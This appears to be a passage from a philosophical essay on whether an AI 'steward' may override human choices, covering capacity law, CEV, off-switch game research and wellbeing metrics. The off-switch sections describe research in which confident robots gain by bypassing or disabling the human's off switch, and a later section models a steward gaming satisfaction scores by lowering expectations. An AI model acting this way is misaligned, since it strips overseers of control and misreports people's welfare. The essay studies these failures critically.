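Under the most influential test of capacity, a patient must be able to express a choice, understand the relevant facts, appreciate that those facts apply to their own case, and reason about the options. Clinicians assess these abilities for one decision at a time, so someone may have the capacity to choose a meal but not to consent to heart surgery. They should make the assessment under favourable conditions, for example between doses of a drug that causes drowsiness.

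Appreciation is the least obvious of the four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an elderly woman with dementia who refused to have her gangrenous feet amputated. She could repeat what the surgeons had told her, but she talked about what she would do once her feet had healed, so she may not have believed that anything was seriously wrong. In a 1994 English case, a psychiatric patient with schizophrenia refused the amputation of a gangrenous leg. The judge found that he had understood the information, believed it in his own way and made a clear choice, so the hospital could not operate without his consent. The two patients refused much the same operation but reached their refusals differently.

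England and Wales put a similar test into law with the Mental Capacity Act 2005. *Taking capacity seriously?* (Ruck Keene, Kane and colleagues, 2019) sets out its rules. Everyone must presume that an adult has capacity until someone shows otherwise, and must take all practicable steps to help the person decide before concluding that they cannot. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide merely because they make an unwise decision. A person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision.

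Under these rules, Ada clearly has capacity. She can explain what an 85% chance of closure means, accept that it applies to her shop, compare the bakery with a comfortable retirement and say which she prefers. Even if the steward thinks her decision is unwise, that is not evidence that she lacks capacity.

The rules also stop a steward from treating every human choice as too ill-informed to count, which Feinberg's view would allow. Being less intelligent than a machine is not an impairment of the mind or brain. The test is whether Ada can cope with this decision, regardless of how her abilities compare with her assessor's. Theorists of capacity also hold that on any acceptable test, most ordinary adults must have capacity most of the time, a constraint they call inclusivity. They therefore hesitate to require patients to foresee how each outcome would feel. Psychologists have found that most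 people are poor at this, so the requirement would disqualify nearly everyone.

One widely accepted rule would give a steward more room to intervene. Like Feinberg, some theorists raise the standard of competence as the possible harm increases, so a patient might be competent to accept a safe, life-saving treatment but not to refuse it. Critics reply that ability does not change with the stakes. A cook who makes a perfect omelette nine times in ten is no worse at it when the omelette decides her admission to chef school. Defenders can agree but still want a lower chance of error when an error would do more harm. Their reasoning is sensible, but it makes the test depend less on Ada's abilities and more on the assessor's opinion of the outcome. A steward that thought retirement much better for her could keep raising the standard she must meet to choose the bakery.

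Even courts find these judgements difficult. Ruck Keene and colleagues studied 40 published disputes about capacity from the first ten years of the Court of Protection, the specialist court that applies the Act. Judges found that the person had capacity in 13 cases and lacked it in 22, and reached different answers for different decisions in the other five. When judges found incapacity and specified which ability was missing, it was nearly always the ability to use or weigh information. This is also the legal criterion that is easiest to confuse with weighing things differently from the assessor. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the whole method, partly because it presumes that an assessor can accurately judge what goes on in someone's mind. A steward might judge this better than a psychiatrist can, but it would still have to decide how well a person must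 weigh information to have capacity.

### Children, dementia, addiction and suicidal crisis

The law usually treats children by status, which means that a fixed characteristic such as age determines whether they may decide for themselves, whatever their abilities. But in the *Gillick* case of 1985, the House of Lords held that a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if they understand enough about it. English courts later held that a court could still override a competent child's refusal of life-saving treatment. A steward could test every child individually and drop the age threshold altogether. This would give some twelve-year-olds freedoms they deserve, but some nineteen-year-olds might lose theirs. A fixed age is crude, but it protects every adult above it from having to prove they are capable. The steward could sensibly use individual tests to give children more say, while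 leaving adults the legal presumption that they can decide.

Dementia can set a person's earlier wishes against their present ones. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (no relation of Gerald) discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy with her simple days. He imagined that years before, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other illness once she had dementia. Dworkin argued that doctors should respect it, because the competent Margo was entitled to shape her life as a whole. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska replied that many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's still value things, even when they can no longer keep track of the facts needed to pursue them. She thought carers should help these people pursue what they value now, within reason, instead of following the old directive.

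If Ada develops dementia at eighty, she might be unable to sign a lease or understand a tax bill but still care a great deal about making bread. On Jaworska's view, the steward should handle the lease and let her bake. A steward would be well suited to this kind of help, because it could take over exactly the tasks she could no longer do.

Addiction is harder to fit into the test, since a person can know every fact about a drug, apply those facts to their own life and still take it. Anorexia raises the same difficulty, and researchers have studied it more closely with the standard test. Tan, Hope and Stewart interviewed ten young women with the illness, who scored about as well as healthy people on understanding and reasoning. Most intended to keep losing weight, even at the risk of death, and one explained, "Although I didn't mind dying, I really didn't want to". The researchers suggested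 that the illness had produced these values, and that the values should therefore not count as other unusual values do. But doctors define anorexia partly by the desire to be very thin, so saying that anorexia causes the desire explains little. The suggestion would also be dangerous if a steward adopted it, because the steward could describe any value it disliked as a symptom.

Prior consent is a better solution for addiction. Many gamblers ask casinos to put them on a list and turn them away. A steward could offer the same service for money, alcohol or anything else a person fears they won't be able to resist, with an end date and a delay before cancellation. The steward would then be following the person's own considered view, and would not need to show that they were incapable of deciding at the time.

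The rule that capable people decide for themselves is hardest to defend in a suicidal crisis. Studies have found that many depressed patients do well on the standard test of capacity, but critics think depression can change how people weigh risks by making them care less about their own lives. Tom, who wants to kill himself after a disappointment although he knows he will probably change his mind, might pass too. The reasons to stop him are that his loss would be great and permanent, that he himself expects the wish to pass, and that a delay would do him little harm. These reasons would not justify overriding him permanently. They are also much weaker in the entry's example of a dialysis patient who cannot have a transplant and, after long experience of the treatment, would rather die than continue it. The steward should keep Tom safe and get him help, then let him make his own decisions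 about his life when the crisis is over.

### How chatbots step in now

Companies that run chatbots already have to make some of these judgements on a very large scale, with much less knowledge than a steward would have. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates, from data OpenAI released in autumn 2025, that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. OpenAI told NPR that it trains the system to recognise signs of risk, including indirect ones. In May 2026 the company added an optional feature called Trusted Contact, which lets a user name someone the system can contact if the user seems to be in danger.

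ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature is a small Ulysses contract. The user chooses the person in advance, so contacting that person during a crisis carries out the user's own plan. This is a good model for a steward, but it protects only people who set it up. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported that someone already in crisis might struggle to do that. OpenAI could fix much of this by asking every user about the feature when they open an account.

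Intervening without prior consent is riskier because crises are rare among users. Suppose that 150 of every 100,000 users are in crisis each week, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 135 people in crisis and about 1,000 who were not, so only about one flag in eight would be right. At that rate, showing a helpline number to everyone flagged makes sense, but sending the police to all of them would be terrible. A steward with a far better detector could justify stronger steps, though it should still prefer ones that a wrongly flagged person could easily ignore.

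Safeguards for minors apply because the user is a minor, whether or not the user agrees to them. In August 2026 OpenAI began to introduce ChatGPT for Teens, and Bonifacic reported that the company would try to enrol all young users automatically (*ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*, 2026). The teen version aims to filter out content that promotes self-harm, violence or eating disorders (Koh, *mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors*, 2026). OpenAI's system estimates who is under 18 and moves them to a teen account. Its mistakes can restrict adults who are entitled to choose, or give children the adult version. Koh thinks governments should make age checks compulsory.

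Critics disagree about whether such measures do too little or too much. Child safety experts told Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, that OpenAI must first prove it can be trusted. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that in October a watchdog group found that some of the guardrails did not work as intended and called the product an "unacceptable risk" to children. TechRadar's *'Unacceptable risk'* adds that parents were not getting the warnings they expected. Ambrose (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in American states. Her *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* argues against age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans, which she thinks legislators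 have copied from failed attempts to regulate social media. She prefers parental controls and narrow safeguards against documented harms.

The watchdog's findings matter more here than the dispute over age checks. Few people deny that adults may protect children from encouragement to harm themselves. But a safeguard that fails can be worse than having no safeguard if parents rely on it and watch their children less closely.

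### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) makes the most ambitious use of hypothetical consent in writing about AI. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this could tell Fred, let him look inside, hand him box B, destroy box A, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him make the mistake so that he learns to be careful. Yudkowsky argues that simply handing over box A would not really help Fred, although he asked for it. In a sense, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition.

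A steward's method of helping matters. Suppose Fred is trying to guess where a diamond is. If the steward tells him, he still makes the choice. If it secretly moves the diamond to where he guessed, he gets what he wanted but comes to believe his guesses are better than they are.

Extrapolating someone's wishes means working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wish they were. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, but he also believes hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it. If he felt less hatred, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

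Yudkowsky names three things that can make an extrapolation less trustworthy:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and nobody can say more than that, your wish has spread.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. You would turn down the banana if you got it and complain if you did not.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. At a short distance you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At a medium distance you would need a long education before it seemed obvious, and at a long distance you would find it incomprehensible.

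If Ada knew, as the steward does, that the cellar of the shop she wants to rent floods every spring, she would want a different shop. That wish is a short distance from what she wants now. If ten years of studying philosophy would persuade her that owning things is a mistake, and she would then want to give away the bakery, that wish is at least a medium distance away.

Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should carry out humanity's extrapolated wishes wherever those wishes agree strongly enough. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. Agreement depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. Where wishes do not agree, the AI should leave people alone. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal,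 gives the example of an AI that should prevent human extinction, which nearly everyone would want, but should not interfere with people's pizza toppings.

The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Suppose there are a hundred ways the future could go. If the AI wrongly rules out one, people still have 99, but if it wrongly steers everyone into one, they lose the other 99. Yudkowsky gives an example in which people's distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. This would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all of it. When an extrapolation becomes too uncertain, the AI should consult a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

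This asymmetry would keep the steward from pushing Ada into a career she never chose, but not from blocking her loan, since that is also a way of telling her to stop. The steward could even claim that her future self was warning her. The hundred futures belong to everyone, and it is reasonable to want a way to stop the ones that would ruin humanity. But Ada's plan threatens only her own savings, and the bakery is still hers to choose even though she could start other businesses.

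Yudkowsky was much more restrictive about how people should treat their friends. He thought a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". His reasons were that people are bad at extrapolating and have evolved a tendency to meddle in other people's lives for their own good. He did not apply this limit to a superhuman AI. In his view, a genie that warned Fred about a dangerous wish, and then granted it because Fred angrily told it to stop arguing, would be not much better than a murderer.

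Both of Yudkowsky's reasons concern human failings, so they would be weak reasons to limit a steward that predicted well and had no urge to meddle. But the genie example does not show that the limit disappears. A genie that refuses Fred a fatal wish is declining to take part in a death, and it need not control anything else he does. If Ada has heard the odds and still disagrees, the steward could decline to bake for her without ordering the bank to refuse her.

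### Two objections to hypothetical consent

Ronald Dworkin raised the best-known objection to hypothetical consent in 1973, while criticising John Rawls's theory that just principles are those people would agree to under fair conditions. He wrote that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose that on Monday a man does not know his painting is valuable and would have sold it for $100. On Tuesday he learns what it is worth. Nobody can make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed to on Monday.

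Yudkowsky could reply that extrapolated wishes are based on more knowledge, whereas the owner would have sold because he knew too little. But suppose the owner refuses a generous offer on Wednesday that he would have accepted with perfect knowledge of the art market. The buyer still may not leave the money and take the painting. The owner's hypothetical agreement is evidence about what would benefit him, and he might be grateful to hear it, but it gives the buyer no right to the painting.

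Hypothetical consent works better for an unconscious patient, because there is no actual decision for it to replace. The surgeon has to act, and the patient's probable wishes are a much better guide than the surgeon's own. Hypothetical consent also works better for trivial matters where asking would be a nuisance. In an example from Arbital, a friend asks for orange juice, the refrigerator contains only lemonade, and you bring lemonade. If you guessed wrong, your friend can say so at once and nobody has lost anything.

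The philosopher Connie Rosati objected in 1995 to theories on which a person's good is whatever they would want for themselves if fully informed. Fully knowing what many different lives are like requires experiencing them, and many experiences change the person who has them. A version of Ada who knew from the inside what it is like to be a nun, a surgeon and a soldier might no longer have Ada's temperament or concerns. She might have lost interest in bread, as most adults have in building blocks. It is unclear why Ada should defer to the wishes of someone so different, even if that person began as her.

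Peter Railton, another philosopher, had suggested asking what the informed self would want the ordinary self to want, given the ordinary self's actual life. This is an improvement, because an informed Ada who was bored by bread could still recommend the bakery to someone who loves it. But it makes her an adviser, and Ada needs a reason to trust an adviser who has changed so much. Yudkowsky's measure of distance recognises part of this problem, since he would give extrapolated wishes less force as they become harder to explain. A steward that can talk to Ada has a simpler way to respect the objection. It can tell her what it thinks she would want and see whether she agrees. (It could also make its prediction come true by changing her wishes, which would be a different wrong.)

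### The off-switch game

Some AI researchers hoped that uncertainty would make a machine accept refusals without any rule requiring it to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot whose only goal is the good of a particular human, but which is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The off switch can stand for any refusal, such as Ada's when the steward offers to move her savings into a pension.

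Suppose the action has a 0.8 probability of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.2 probability of being worth −20. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it waits for a human who always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot does better by leaving the off switch alone because the human's choice gives it information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by waiting for a perfectly rational human, and that it does strictly better if it thinks the action might be either good or bad.

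Real people make mistakes, so suppose the human misjudges good and bad actions alike with probability *e*. Waiting then yields 8(1 − *e*) from good actions that go ahead and loses 4*e* from bad ones that the human wrongly allows, for a total of 8 − 12*e*. This is more than 4 as long as *e* is below one third, so even a rather unreliable human is worth consulting.

The result changes as the robot becomes more confident. The table keeps the same payoffs and raises the probability that the action is good.

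| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 − 12*e* | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% |
| 0.98 | 9.4 | 9.8 − 10.2*e* | 3.9% |
| 0.998 | 9.94 | 9.98 − 10.02*e* | 0.4% |

A robot that is 98% sure should ignore anyone who makes mistakes more than about 4% of the time. Nearly everyone choosing a pension probably makes mistakes more often than that.

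Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more favorable model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With one plausible setting of that model, the human would wrongly stop the good action about 12% of the time and wrongly allow the bad one about 2% of the time. For the robot that is 80% sure, waiting would then be worth about 7, compared with 4 for acting. For the robot that is 98% sure, waiting would be worth about 8.6, still less than the 9.4 it gets by acting.

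The researchers recognised this and thought it was right for some humans. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. They also recognised that making the robot doubt everything would not solve the problem, because a robot that is too unsure about what people want is useless. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. They noted that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, gather the information it needed and then decide for itself. A steward would have other sources, including years of Ada's spending, sleep and conversation.

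In this game, Ada differs from a toddler only in degree. The robot waits for her answer because it is useful evidence, and stops waiting when that evidence is no longer worth the risk of her making a mistake. Like Bob's doctor, the robot may always do what she wants without accepting that the decision is hers.

### Should robots obey?

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, reached a similar result for orders. They modeled a human who gives a series of orders and sometimes gets them wrong. One robot always obeys. Another uses the orders to estimate what the human cares about, then does whatever is best by that estimate. They proved that if the human is not perfectly rational, an ideal robot of the second kind does better than the obedient one. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows an order only when that order is the best one. The more irrational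 the human, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but the more slowly it learns.

The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of human preferences. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which the model was wrong. A robot that considered features the human did not care about obeyed more than it needed to but still did well. A robot whose model left out something the human did care about obeyed too little and could do worse than one that simply followed orders, and the researchers warned that this can easily happen.

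A steward could easily make this mistake about Ada. Suppose its model includes her income, health and leisure but not the value she places on having built something herself. Her decision to open the bakery would then look like an error, and each further step towards it would look like more evidence of poor judgement. Milli and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, in which the robot obeys during a trial period and checks how often its model would have led it to obey a first order. If it would not almost always have obeyed, the model probably leaves something out, and the robot should go on obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

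Later research has mostly confirmed that uncertainty alone is a fragile reason to defer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the original game to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, none of which represents a right to refuse.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a human and an AI who each know things the other does not. In one example, an AI has some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the AI knows which of the two the code suits. Mistakes with old code do little harm, but new code can crash an old machine. If the AI always asks first, the expected payoff is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the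 payoff rises to 1.75. So an AI can have a reason to bypass the off switch even when the human is perfectly rational. The paper also proves that giving the human more information can sometimes make the AI ask less, and that an AI that knows everything the human knows never needs to ask, so a steward that knew Ada well enough would almost never need to ask her.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, add that some choices that look like mistakes may not be. People sometimes face options they cannot rank, such as a bakery and a secure old age. If forced to choose, they may choose differently on different days. A robot that assumes people can rank every pair of options will treat this as irrational and trust them less. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want AI systems to allow for incomplete preferences.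 They also argue that an instruction to shut down should have strict priority over whatever else the AI is doing, so that no gain from finishing the task, however large, could outweigh it.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds a system of this type. It gives an AI five separate goals in order of importance: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and being useful. The goals are weighted so that no amount of usefulness can make up for a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that, in the single-round game, such an AI always waits for the human, however sure it is about the action and however often the human makes mistakes.

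A steward's respect for refusal therefore has to be an aim or a rule of its own. If it comes only from uncertainty about what Ada wants, it will shrink as the steward learns more about her. Giving refusal strict priority means the steward will sometimes stand by while a capable person makes a bad mistake. Nayebi also shows that deferring and doing good are logically independent, so an AI can obey every command to stop and still leave people worse off. His guarantee that people will benefit on average assumes that the human reliably presses the switch when the action would do more harm than stopping. The rule also needs exceptions for toddlers and for adults who really cannot decide for themselves, and the test of who can decide should not become stricter as the steward becomes cleverer.

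## Measured wellbeing and what it leaves out

Even a steward that never overrode a refusal would have to decide which clinics to build, which diseases to study first and what to suggest when Ada asks for advice. It would also need to find out whether its decisions left people better off, and the obvious way is to ask them. Their answers are too useful to ignore, but a steward could also raise the wellbeing people report without doing them any good.

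### Ways of measuring a life

Researchers most often measure wellbeing with a single question, asking people how satisfied they are with their life as a whole, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). The question is easy to ask, and the answers usually fall when people lose a job or a partner. It also puts very different things on one scale. *Is Money Overrated?* (Perez-Truglia and Rubião, 2026) uses life satisfaction to study whether people expect a higher income to bring more satisfaction than it does, and so give money too much weight in their choices. If Ada were making that mistake about her savings, she would probably want to know.

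A second method records how people feel during the day. Researchers may message people at random moments to ask how they feel, or have them divide the previous day into episodes and rate each one. This helps show which activities people enjoy because it relies less on memory and on people's general theories about their own lives. But these ratings alone would mislead a steward into encouraging parents to watch more television. In a 2004 study by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, which used the episode method, 909 working women in Texas rated looking after their children only slightly above housework and below watching television.

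Flourishing scales cover more of life. The best known, by the Harvard epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, has two questions on each of six subjects: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, close relationships, and financial security. The Global Flourishing Study uses these questions in yearly surveys of more than 200,000 people in 22 countries. In its first results, published in 2025, rich countries tended to do well on financial security and on how people rated their lives overall, but several did worse than poorer countries on meaning.

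A steward could also watch what people choose instead of asking them questions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that choices reflect addiction, impulse and social pressure as well as values, and that a record of choices doesn't distinguish between them. The paper describes how a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for a recommendation system, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for its investors.

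### Points per person per year

Some economists compare policies by how much they raise life satisfaction. Their unit, the WELLBY, is a one-point increase on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. Suppose a debt advice service costs £2 million and raises the life satisfaction of 5,000 people by 0.2 points for two years. It produces 5,000 × 0.2 × 2 = 2,000 WELLBYs at £1,000 each. British Treasury guidance from 2021 values a WELLBY at about £13,000, so the service would be worth about 13 times what it costs.

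This method makes it possible to compare debt advice with a new bus route, and it counts troubles such as loneliness that hardly appear in economic statistics. It also assumes that going from 2 to 3 is worth as much as going from 8 to 9, that one person's 7 means the same as another's, and that ten people gaining a tenth of a point is as good as one person gaining a whole point. These assumptions are tolerable when a government is choosing between two services and has no better way to compare them.

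Adding up WELLBYs is harder to accept when the sum concerns one person's plans. If the steward predicts that running the bakery would lower Ada's life satisfaction from 7 to 6 for three years, blocking her loan adds three WELLBYs to its total. Ada might like to hear the forecast. But she may care about things that the life-satisfaction question doesn't measure, and she never agreed to maximise the steward's total.

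### How a score can rise while a life does not improve

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which are desires that have shrunk or shifted to fit the options available. He contrasted them with deliberate attempts to want less, which Stoics and Buddhists recommend. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because they were out of reach, without ever deciding to.

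The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in India. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They felt no anger about this until a government programme taught them to see their situation as unjust. The programme may well have lowered their satisfaction, and a steward judged by satisfaction scores would then have had a reason to cancel it.

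The idea of adaptive preferences is easy to abuse. Many people who become disabled go on to rate their lives highly, and outsiders who attribute this to lowered expectations may not know what those lives are like. A steward that could dismiss any contentment as adaptive would never have to believe people who said they were content. It would do better to widen people's options, tell them about the new ones and ask again what they prefer. If a woman has been offered schooling, a job and a home of her own and still prefers the life she has, the steward has lost its main reason for doubting her.

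Lowered expectations are more worrying when the steward causes them. Suppose it has ten units of effort to spend on a town. Each unit spent on real improvements, such as better clinics and shorter commutes, raises average life satisfaction by 0.1 points. Each unit spent on lowering expectations, perhaps by filling the news with stories about worse places to live, raises it by 0.3 points. Suppose too that lower expectations change only the standard by which people grade their lives, not their health, friendships or daily moods.

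| Units spent on real improvement | Units spent on lowering expectations | Rise in the score | Rise due to real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 3.0 | 0 |

A steward that maximises the score puts all ten units into lowering expectations and reports a gain of three points, though nothing has improved. It would make the same choice if lowering expectations yielded only 0.11 points per unit, since any advantage over real improvement is enough. Inspectors trying to subtract the false gains would have to catch more than two thirds of them before real improvement yielded more points per unit. The steward need not intend to deceive anyone. If it tries many policies and keeps the ones after which scores go up, it will drift towards whatever raises scores most per unit.

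Recording people's feelings through the day would defeat this trick, because their moods have not changed, but drugs or electrodes can change moods directly. After his operation, Williamson's Sledge would report a good mood every time a researcher messaged him. A flourishing scale is harder to cheat because it covers so many parts of life, but it too relies on what people believe about their lives. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined a businessman who thinks his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when all of them are deceiving him for their own gain. He would rate his close relationships highly.

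### Nozick's argument

Whether the businessman is missing anything depends on whether a life can go badly for someone who never notices. Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974) describes a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain while you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend. In a 1989 version, you would enter for life and forget having done so, and friendly beings from another galaxy would look after the machines, so nobody would need you outside. Nozick expected most people to refuse. He thought we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it, and that we want contact with a reality that people did not make.

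His target was hedonism, and his argument has roughly these steps:

1. If hedonism is true, whichever life contains more pleasure and less suffering is better for the person living it.
2. Life in the machine would contain more pleasure and less suffering than ordinary life.
3. So if hedonism is true, plugging in would be better for nearly everyone.
4. Most reasonable people would refuse to plug in, even when told to ignore their duties to others and to trust the machine.
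5. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake, and the best explanation of that is that it really is good for them.
6. So hedonism is probably false.

The same reasoning counts against any theory on which only mental states matter. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains, the fifth step has to be an inference to the best explanation, because something isn't proven valuable just because most people value it. For decades philosophers treated the argument as nearly decisive, but Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out empirical objections to its fourth and fifth steps.

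### Testing the machine on people

Nozick was right that most people would choose reality over his experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers reported that 66 of 79 first-year students (84%) preferred reality when given the 1974 version. But many of their reasons had little to do with the value of reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused had rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others said they had responsibilities, or that coming out every two years, as the 1974 version allows, would be depressing.

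Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy, suspected that people were attached to the life they had. In his 2010 version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education described it, a man comes to your door, tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard gave each variant of this story to 24 students. When the story did not describe the life outside, 54% chose reality. When they were told they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did, and when they were told they were really in a maximum security prison, 13% did.

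The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes only the 13%, which makes the reversal look more dramatic than it was. Few people would leave a pleasant life for prison, whatever they thought of reality. The Monaco figure is more informative, because half the students turned down a real life of wealth and ease to stay where they were. Status quo bias is the psychologists' term for an unreasonable preference for the way things already are. But groups of 24 are small, and the students may have been reluctant to lose the people they knew. Basil Smith raised this second point in 2011. He also gave a similar story to a broader group of people in two countries, stressing that they would have to start a new life outside, and 71% chose to stay in the machine, compared with 59% in De Brigard's closest version.

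Weijers tried to remove status quo bias from both sides of the choice. In his version, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and that nearly all his best experiences came from the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good. When Weijers asked what would be best for Boris, leaving aside everyone else, about 55% said the machine, compared with 16% who would plug in themselves in Nozick's version. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) attributes 16 of these 40 percentage points to removing distractions from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to dividing Boris's past equally between the two lives. So status quo bias explains only part of the resistance to the machine.

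Relationships explain another part. In the same work, Weijers asked 140 Americans about a cleaned-up version of the original offer, and 42% thought accepting would be best for them. In a second group of 101, who were told that their friends and families had already gone into machines of their own, 68% thought so. People who had felt depressed in the past week were also more likely to accept. Weijers tested many variables, so this may be chance, though a real link would not be surprising. People who want to leave reality because it is miserable have a strong claim to a steward's help in improving it.

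In all of Weijers's versions the machine offers more pleasure than reality does, so someone could choose it and still think that reality matters. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) changed the Boris story so that both lives would be equally happy. Of 81 people, 73 said that Boris should choose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study badly flawed because people could not answer that the two lives were equally good. The criticism is fair, but Rowland had asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Most said that reality mattered in itself.

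In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Arrieta Zefferino had people choose on behalf of others whose beliefs differed from the truth. Of the participants, 42% treated a person's welfare as independent of what the person believed, 22% treated it as depending only on beliefs, and 29% cared about both. The results are reasonably consistent if most people think that how life feels matters a great deal and that reality matters too. On that view, Nozick's argument is weaker than the textbooks suggested, but hedonism is still wrong.

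### What the hedonist can say

Hedonists can explain why people want contact with reality without agreeing that it is good in itself. Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, including those that seem unrelated to it. People who keep in touch with the facts and have real friends usually end up happier, so we learn to want these things for their own sake, and we still want them when we imagine a machine that would make us happy without them. This plausibly explains how the desire arises. But many things we first want as a means to something else become part of what we care about, and Silverstein needs a further reason to think that satisfying this desire adds nothing to a life.

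Rowland's result is less of a problem for hedonists than it looks. When two lives are equally pleasant, choosing the real one sacrifices no pleasure, so anyone even slightly unsure about hedonism should choose it. Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek add that people may be judging which life is more admirable, or does more for others, instead of which is better for the person living it, and these questions are hard to keep apart. Hedonists still have to accept that the deceived businessman loses nothing so long as he never finds out, and many people will think that is reason enough to reject hedonism.

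Pure pleasure also poses a problem for hedonists. In a 2021 study at a Chinese university, Inglis described a future in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that produces a constant high but no imaginary life. Only 5.3% thought we should want this future. Respondents may have pictured something boring or squalid, though the description ruled this out. Even so, a steward that maximised reported mood would be heading for a future that few of them thought we should want.

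The status quo findings also give a steward reason to be careful about relying on approval after the fact. If people tend to prefer whichever life they are already living, a steward could move them into machines without asking and then truthfully report that most of them wanted to stay. Their wish to stay would be poor evidence that the move was right.

### Two proposals to train AI for wellbeing

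Developers already train chatbots partly on a measure of very short-term satisfaction. People compare two answers and pick the one they like better, and training makes similar answers more likely. But users sometimes give higher ratings to conversations that weaken their control over their own lives. Two papers from 2026 propose aiming for something that lasts longer.

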